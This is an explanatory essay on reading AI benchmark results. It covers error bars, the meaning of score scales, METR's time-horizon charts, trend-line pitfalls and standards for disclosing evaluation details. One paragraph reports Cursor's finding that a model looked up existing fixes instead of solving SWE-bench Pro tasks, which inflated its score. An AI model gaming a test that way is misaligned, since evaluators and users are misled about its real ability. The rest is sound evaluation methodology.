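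If two models have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the gap between their scores is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, that probability is about 0.6%. Two 95% intervals can therefore overlap by more than a quarter of their length while the difference is still significant at the 5% level.

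Error bars can also leave out the variation due to the choice of questions. In a label quoted by Arawjo, Anthropic describes its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", which suggests that they cover only variation between attempts at the same problem. Anthropic's standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 fit this reading. If the choice of tasks is included, a single run on 66 tasks with a score of 56% has a standard error of 6.1 points. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay around 3.6 points if the model's chances of success were evenly spread from 0 to 100% across tasks. Anthropic's smaller figures are suitable for comparing models on those 66 tasks, but they overstate how precisely the benchmark measures command-line skill in general.

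### What error bars leave out

Repeating a test doesn't correct a mistake that affects every run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A model could fail such a task every time, and that consistency would shrink the error bar.

Leaked answers can also produce consistent scores. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of the model's successful SWE-bench Pro attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but that model's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

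Error bars also leave out the effects of a different harness, machine or judge model, and the inflation from publishing the best of several variants. Claims about training methods have a further source of noise, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open models and found that only four mentioned more than one training run. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs differed by about 2 points, much less than the 18 points that the whole training process added.

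### When small gains add up

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equal. If one model's true score on GPQA Diamond is 85% and another's is 80%, an unpaired comparison of single runs will detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

Several differences that are not significant individually can be convincing together. Suppose a new model leads by 2 points on each of eight separate benchmarks, and the standard error of each difference is 2.5 points. No single lead is significant. But the average lead is also 2 points, and its standard error is only 2.5 ÷ √8, or about 0.9, which puts it 2.3 standard errors above zero. Chan made this kind of argument against OpenAI's analysis of its GPT-4 biological weapons test.

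This calculation requires all the results, including the unfavourable ones. If two equally good models are tested on 13 benchmarks, there is a 49% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 95% level by chance, so one significant result in a long table is weak evidence of a real difference. The errors in the measured gains must also be independent. A harness that suits the new model could raise all eight scores, and averaging wouldn't remove the bias.

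When there are few results, a difference that mostly runs in one direction can be weak evidence. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements, and six of the seven developers that published a score had reported a higher one than Epoch AI measured. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least that uneven would still occur one time in eight.

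## Reading a trend line of progress over time

People usually judge how fast AI is improving by the slope of benchmark scores plotted against release dates. That slope can mislead even when every score is accurate, fairly obtained and well outside the range of chance. It measures the pace of progress only if a ten-point gain represents as much improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and on most benchmarks nobody knows whether it does.

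### Points that are not equal units

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) describes the typical benchmark as a mixed set of tasks, scored by the share a model solves. The designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

Five hypothetical models, each better than the last by the same amount, take a test of 100 tasks in five levels of difficulty. The first model can solve only the easiest level, and each later model can solve one more. If the test has 60 tasks at the third level and 10 at each other level, the models score 10%, 20%, 80%, 90% and 100%, which looks like a breakthrough followed by a plateau. If the 60 tasks are at the fifth level instead, the scores are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%, and the apparent breakthrough comes two models later.

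Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its three main tiers. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. It may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 problems needed. The score would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking which problems the model solved. Even the ranking of models is a little unreliable, because some models solved fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the hardest ones.

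Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses temperature to make the same point. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. Without a scale like that for AI capability, nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

Some useful readings of a trend line don't require every benchmark point to represent the same amount of progress. A benchmark can show roughly which of two models is better, when a model first managed a particular task, and how long one company took to match another's score. If one company's model reached 60% in March and a rival's reached 60% in November, the rival was eight months behind on that test.

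Lizka worries less about scales with natural units, such as the profit an agent makes, how much faster people work with AI help, or METR's time horizons. (She discloses that she is friends with a researcher who worked on the horizons.) She also accepts scores that belong to the activity itself, such as Elo ratings in a game, and is cautiously open to benchmarks with unusually careful sampling. Her example is GDPval, which tries to take a representative sample of office work and has judges compare a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which.

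### Combining many benchmarks

Lizka doubts that averaging dozens of benchmarks would cancel out the different ways they distort the scale. Benchmarks resemble one another, so 20 that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. Designers also tend to write tasks that separate current models, which could stretch the scale where those models have similar abilities.

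The strongest argument for a composite index comes from Ho and colleagues, who calculated each model's capability without using release dates. The best models' capability still rose in nearly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The units also have a definite meaning, because a given rise in capability always adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark.

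Ho and colleagues then checked the index against METR's time horizons. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This supports the index, though part of the fit is to be expected, because any two measures that rise over the years will be correlated. The researchers acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's abilities.

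The paper's conversion from index to time horizon also shows that such figures are rough. The main text equates 0.55 units a year with a doubling of the time horizon about every 5 months, but the correct calculation, in a footnote, gives about 4. The interval for the slope alone corresponds to doubling times from 3.4 to 5 months.

In November 2026, METR used an index of this kind to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's composite index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 and the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speed-up but had no decisive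 evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Describing progress as "1.9 times as fast" assumes that a unit near the top of the scale equals a unit lower down, but such indices are weakest near the top. Ho and colleagues thought their index probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. Such an error can make the latest models look too capable and the recent slope too steep.

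Other evidence does point to a speed-up, though perhaps a narrower one. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them easy to train for. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in pace.

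### Jumps made by the scoring rule

A scoring rule can bend a trend line even when all the tasks are equally hard. If a single mistake ruins a 30-step job, as it did the earlier 50-step one, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% increases the share of completed jobs from 4% to 74% (0.9^30 and 0.99^30). The table shows five releases of a model whose per-step error rate halves with each release.

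| Release | Steps right | Gain | Whole jobs right | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | | 0.1% | |
| 2 | 90% | 10 points | 4% | 4 points |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 21% | 17 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 47% | 25 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 69% | 22 |

A chart of the steps shows progress tapering off, while a chart of whole jobs shows almost no ability for two releases and then rapid improvement.

In 2022, researchers discussed "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method caused many of these jumps. On arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve abruptly when an answer counted only if every digit was right. Scoring the same answers by how close they came to the correct one showed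 smooth improvement.

A sudden jump in the score doesn't show that the model changed suddenly, even though all-or-nothing success is often what matters in practice. A bank transfer with one of its ten digits wrong is useless, and METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Someone who tracks both columns of the table would see the third release's jump coming. Tracking only whole jobs would make the jump a surprise, while someone who tracks only steps might dismiss the model just as it became useful.

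### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known trend line in AI is METR's chart of time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, published on November 20. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

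The number rests on how long people take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the version of the chart that METR updated until May 2026, which used 228 tasks. METR typically had about four software engineers attempt each task under a timer and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there was no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and METR used an expert's value instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

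log-odds of success = α − β × log2(human time)

Here α is higher for a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The log-odds are zero at a length of 2^(α/β), which is the 50% time horizon.

A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but few people would hand over work to a model that fails half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the rest of the curve relating success rate to task length.

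| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | About 4 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | About 12.5 hours |

The headline figure of two hours therefore overstates what GPT-5 could do reliably, and it doesn't show that the model could do some tasks that take a person more than a day's work. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute, but nobody could check that. METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% faulty. If 2% were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

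Near its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than getting each task right half the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50% suggests, and a user who learns which tasks the model can do can get much better results than 50%.

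### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, which suits a quantity that has grown by similar factors each year. The axis also matches the curve METR fits, in which each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that last assumption by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart, so even one of Lizka's exceptions has units that don't always represent equal increases in difficulty.

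The correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of which moved outside METR's 95% intervals. It changes little for recent models. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their direct estimates of ability instead of horizons, the points almost coincided with METR's after rescaling. Their calculation doesn't use release dates, so they don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those already tested.

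### How wide the intervals are

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. It had just raised the number of tasks that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but within weeks its *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written soon after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this one model equals about 13 months of progress.

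In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction, but the tasks had changed in between, so the two figures may not be comparable.

METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individual engineers differ from one another. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

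The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so for now the pace of progress is better established than its level. Multiplying all the human times by the same number shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR gave its longest tasks to its best engineers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

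### The same series on two axes

The table shows where six horizons would appear on a chart 20 centimetres tall. The linear axis runs from zero to 27 hours and the logarithmic one from one minute to 27 hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses the figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizons come from different versions of METR's tasks, so they illustrate the difference between the axes better than the exact pace of progress.

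| Model | Date | Horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.05 cm | 3.8 cm |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 1.1 cm | 12.2 cm |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1.7 cm | 13.3 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 3.6 cm | 15.3 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 8.9 cm | 17.8 cm |
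| Longest public horizon | November 2026 | 27 h | 20 cm | 20 cm |

On the linear axis, the line looks flat for two years and then rises steeply. Steady doubling produces this shape, so it isn't evidence that progress recently sped up. The latest doubling always fills the top half of a linear chart, so the bend appears just before the chart's last date, whatever that date is. A real change of pace is visible only on the logarithmic axis, as a change in slope.

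The logarithmic axis can mislead too. It gives the rise from 2 hours to 4 the same height as the rise from 12 to 24, though the second adds six times as many hours. It also makes the uncertainty look smaller. The interval for Opus 4.6 would take up about 7 centimetres on the logarithmic axis and 45 on the linear one, more than twice the height of the chart.

In August 2026, Elon Musk posted a chart of blue bars rising from July 2023 to July 2026, with the comment that AI is a "supersonic tsunami". Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, pointed out that the chart had no vertical axis, so readers couldn't tell whether it showed spending, data centres or a benchmark. Someone had written "it's so over" beside the tiny bars around November 2024. A quantity that doubled every 3.6 months until July 2026 would have been at about 2% of its final value in November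 2024, even though its growth had never slowed.

### How people misread the chart

METR calculates a model's horizon without considering how long the model takes, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research, so a 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything a person can do in 27 hours. It adds that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or the chance of an AI takeover. In his critical piece *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus grants that METR's researchers never claimed their findings applied to tasks in general, and blames social media posts for that claim. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last months require working with other people, so it is unclear what a horizon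 of several months would mean.

For its November update, METR tested models on some work that software can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results show that progress on such tasks lags but hasn't stopped.

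Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with data on how AI performs on real work inside two companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They were extrapolated from a composite index rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. If the ratio stayed constant, performance on real work would lag the chart by a constant interval, about 18 months for OpenAI at the current pace. Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would be a more serious problem for anyone extrapolating the chart, but the OpenAI trend behind that claim covers only June to October.

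Measuring AI progress is getting harder just as more people rely on the measurements. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so for much of this work human performance is no longer a higher standard to compare them with.

### Checks on any trend line

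The models on a trend line should all be tested with the same harness, or the effect of any change in harness should be measured. When METR changed both its tasks and its harness in January 2026, it re-estimated earlier models' horizons and found that the new harness accounted for a relatively small share of the differences from its previous estimates. Ho and colleagues had less control over harnesses, because many of their scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different ones.

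The token limit per task matters at least as much. When AISI raised its limit twentyfold, the best models' cybersecurity time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at METR's pace, from a change in the test alone. The trend line will be too steep if testers raise the limit over the years, and too shallow if they keep an old limit that is too low for newer models.

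The slope also depends on which models are on the chart. METR leaves out some models that were far behind the best at release, and Ho and colleagues measured their slope only on models that set a record. This is reasonable when the question is how capable the best AI is, whereas an average over all models would fall whenever companies released a batch of small, cheap ones. But including only records biases the scores upward, because a model that scores too high by chance is more likely to set a record than one that scores too low. The slope becomes too steep if this bias grows over time, which could happen as companies release more models and as estimates of long time horizons become less certain.

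The start date can change the estimated trend more than any other choice. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for three periods. The table adds METR's latest figure and shows how long a 5-hour horizon would become after a year at each pace.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | 5 hours becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long run, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times | 17 hours |
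| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 20 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 33 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times | 50 hours |

The steady shortening of the doubling time probably reflects real acceleration, but slopes measured over short periods are noisy. Suppose each horizon estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and someone draws a line through two models released a year apart. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the line will typically give a figure between 2.9 and 4.8 months. If the models were released six months apart, the range widens to between 2.4 and 7.1 months, so the same trend could be reported as either an explosion or a slowdown.

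An analyst who tries several start dates and reports only the steepest trend line is cherry-picking. Choosing the date before looking at the data prevents this, as does tying it to an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model in September 2024. If it is too late for either, the analyst can publish the slope for every possible start date to show readers how much it depends on the date chosen.

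## Reporting a result so that it can be checked

Simple disclosures, such as a list of slopes for different start dates, would expose most of the distortions in AI charts, and the publisher usually has the numbers already.

### What to disclose

| Distortion | What to disclose | What readers can then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated or unnumbered axis | The axis range and the value of every bar or point | Redraw the chart |
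| More computing for one model | Each model's effort setting, token limit, and average tokens and cost per task, with the prices used | Compare scores at equal cost |
| Many attempts counted as one | Attempts per task, the rule for turning them into a score, and what selected the answer | See whether the score describes a single attempt |
| Weak baseline | Each rival's exact version, settings, harness and tools, who tested it, and when | Look for a newer version or an unequal setup |
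| Best of several variants | The number of variants tested and all their scores | Estimate how much the selection inflated the best one |
| Difference within chance | Questions, runs per question, and the standard error with what it covers | Test whether the gap exceeds chance |
| Dropped tasks | How many, which ones and why | Recalculate with all of them failed, then all solved |
| Selected benchmarks | Every benchmark run on the model | See whether the chart shows only the wins |

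The most important items to report are how many attempts a score took and what each task cost, because readers usually can't work these out for themselves. They can correct a truncated axis with a ruler and estimate a standard error from the number of questions. If there is room for only one line under a chart, it should give the attempts and the cost per task for every model shown.

### A disclosure for an invented result

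Suppose a company announces that its new model, B, solves 71% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, nine percentage points more than its older model, A. The company tested A twice, once at its default effort setting and once at a setting that made it cost as much to run as B.

| | Model B | Model A, default | Model A, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score (of 400 tasks) | 71% (284) | 62% (248) | 67% (268) |
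| Tokens read per task | 600,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Tokens written per task | 60,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Price per million tokens, read and written | $1 and $30 | $1 and $25 | $1 and $25 |
| Cost per task | $2.40 | $0.80 | $2.40 |
| Standard error, including choice of tasks | 2.3 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Variants tested | 3 (71%, 69.5%, 68%) | 1 | 1 |

A note under the table gives the other details. The company ran every task in version 2.1 of the benchmark, in its own harness, during one week in November. Each model had one attempt per task, a limit of 2 million tokens and no web access. The chart's axis runs from 0 to 100%. With A at default effort, B solved 66 tasks that A failed, and A solved 30 that B failed. With A at high effort, those counts were 54 and 38.

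With this information, a reader can check the headline in a few minutes. Chance doesn't explain the nine-point lead, since the paired 95% interval runs from 4.3 to 13.7 points. But B cost three times as much per task. At equal cost its lead is 4 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 8.7, so the models might be equally good. B was also the best of three variants, which averaged 69.5%. If the variants differed only by chance, the lead at equal cost would be closer to 2.5 points.

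The nine-point gain is still a true result. Someone who switches from A at its default effort to B can expect roughly that gain, for an extra $1.60 per task. The disclosure gives that buyer a reason to try A at high effort before switching.

### What the existing standards cover

Since 2025, several groups have published standards for reporting evaluations. All of them are voluntary.

The most demanding reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and research. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies can use it to write the safety reports they publish with new models, and outsiders can use it to grade those reports, giving one point for each criterion fully met and half a point for each partly met.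 A report must give the number of questions and a confidence interval, and describe how testers tried to get the model's best performance, including any best-of-n sampling. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs and the maximum tokens or time allowed. None of the criteria covers what a task cost, and for graphs the standard calls only for clear text labels.

One of STREAM's own example answers describes generating five responses per question and keeping "the highest-scoring response", but it doesn't say what scored them. The method is best-of-n if a separate model did the scoring, but if the benchmark's grader did, the result is pass@5, which a user without the answer key couldn't reproduce.

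*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) has a wider scope and asks for less detail. It proposes that developers of any general-purpose model publish a short summary listing each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. The card also covers the languages tested, safety results and outside risk assessments. The paper leaves computing cost to a later version. Its sample cards have no column for the number of questions or the standard error, so readers couldn't tell whether a difference between the scores on two cards was larger than chance would explain.

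*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. An audit card identifies the auditors, who paid them, what access they had to the model, and how much computing, time and funding they could use. The card reports these resources for the audit as a whole, so it could show that the auditors had only a few days, but not that one model used ten times as many resources per task as another.

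*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects existing results and displays warnings beside them, to try to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. Most of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public repository for evaluation data. The warnings show when basic settings are missing, when a benchmark has little documentation, who reported a score, and when two scores may not be comparable. None of them covers cost per task or how a chart is drawn.

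In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of ISED Canada, posted guidance for every kind of evaluator. The institute recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model did the grading, the institute recommends publishing the grading model's version and prompt. The guidance doesn't mention cost per task or charts.

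Two other government documents deal more with running tests than with publishing the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It calls for evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings along the way to record each change and its effect, which would show how many setups they had tried. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US agency NIST, is a draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the last of the draft's three stages covers analysing and reporting results.

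*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), a much smaller project, has the best coverage of cost. It includes a template for a file that a harness can write after each run. The file records tokens read and written, tool calls, elapsed time, and the cost in dollars with the source of the prices. It has no field for a standard error or for rival models.

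| Standard | Who would apply it | Cost per task | Charts | Notable omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM | Developers and evaluators testing for chemical and biological risks | Token or time limit only | Clear labels only | Ordinary capability scores |
| EvalCards | Developers | Left to a later version | No | Number of questions, standard error |
| Audit cards | Auditors | Resources for the whole audit | No | Details of scoring, which it leaves to other guides |
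| Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever | Anyone who contributes results | No warning about it | No | Whether a gap exceeds chance |
| Canadian guidance | All evaluators | No | No | Number of variants tested |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template | Researchers who run agents | Yes | No | Standard error, baselines |

A company could follow all of these standards and still publish a bar chart whose axis starts at 65%.

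### What the law requires

The EU and California regulate what developers must report about evaluations, but mainly for severe risks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the result must reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, that it must hold outside the test, and that others must be able to repeat it. Signatories give their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary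 to assess or reduce the risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could conceivably cover a distorted chart of a bioweapons test but not one of coding scores.

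Neither text requires a company to publish the cost per task behind an ordinary benchmark score. But when Staufer and colleagues compared 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, the EU was the only one of six jurisdictions whose rules touched on everything in an audit card. They used a draft of the code, so the final version may differ. Only 2 of the 21 frameworks called for disclosing the auditors' access and resources.

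### How much evaluators disclose

Ghosh and colleagues applied their software to public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The number of results is 101,843 in the paper's abstract and 101,955 in its main text. They cover 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the software checks only for the temperature and the token limit. For agent benchmarks, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no entry included either of the last two.

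On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers' entries contained none.

These figures probably exaggerate how much developers leave out. The database draws on leaderboards, converted files and volunteers' contributions, so a setting reported in a system card counts as missing if nobody copied it across. A temperature may also be missing because some reasoning models don't let users choose one. The paper also reports that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation, but the software had found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Someone who compares models through a leaderboard still lacks the missing information.

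Outside confirmation is rare too. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold. Chance may explain some of these disagreements, but readers can't tell which without the settings.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after failing to work out why two reports of the same model's SWE-bench Verified score differed by about ten points. They scored twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 1 for full disclosure of an item, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Despite the audit's title, only eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, and the other four introduced older sets of questions and programming problems, such as MMLU and HumanEval.

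| Item | Average of eight agent papers | Average of four older papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Cost was the worst-reported item, and none of the eight agent papers got even partial credit for it. That zero may be slightly too harsh, because a single auditor scored each paper once and, for two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, used only the abstract and code repository after the full text failed to load. The contrast with the older papers is less reliable, because MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it had reported training too. The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it can't show how well companies disclose the cost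 of the scores in their launch posts.

Safety reports contain more detail, but how much varies by company. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. No report included a sample question or specified a result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

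Two of the gaps made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later published a harder method that requires the model to pick every correct answer, and with that method o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have compared the two methods at the time, but anyone who relied on the first result would have missed the improvement.

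Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

AI companies' average score on a broader measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the index, which covers matters ranging from training data to the effects of the companies' models. The researchers revised the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall. Evaluation is also only one part of the index, so the fall doesn't show that companies now disclose less about their benchmark scores.

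### Objections to disclosure

Companies can reasonably keep some details of a harness or an unreleased variant secret from competitors. But secrecy is a poor reason to withhold token counts and cost per task for a model already on sale, since any customer can measure them and Artificial Analysis already publishes them.

Many omissions also look more habitual than strategic. Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. In Staufer and colleagues' survey of 20 evaluation reports, four documents from Google DeepMind scored from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2.

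Security is a stronger objection to publishing details, because a full account of a bioweapons test could help an attacker. STREAM allows a company to show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. ISED Canada similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted organisations and for the developer.

Under such arrangements, the public must trust an outsider whose access depends on the company, as readers of METR's redacted review of Anthropic's research had to. But companies could publish the number of attempts, the standard error and the cost per task even for the most sensitive tests, because these figures raise few security concerns.

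The cost curves that Brown wants can be expensive to produce, and Dhar and colleagues say that a reporting format shouldn't require tests that need excessive computing. A single extra run often provides much of the benefit. In the invented example, a $960 test of A at B's cost cut the lead from nine points to four.

Recording what a run used takes almost no work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi patched two open-source agent harnesses to save these details automatically, with patches of about 30 lines.

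Marketing charts are harder to fix, because most standards apply to technical reports that few people read. For example, the benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 trailed were in its system card but not in its launch post. Dhar and colleagues want developers to link the full evaluation report from every place where people can get the model. A link would help a careful buyer, but it is lost when someone posts a screenshot of the chart. Companies should print the number of attempts, the cost and the error bars inside the image.

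A company can also fill in a form without telling readers much. Google's launch post for Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned a review by its safety committee but gave none of the findings. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key.

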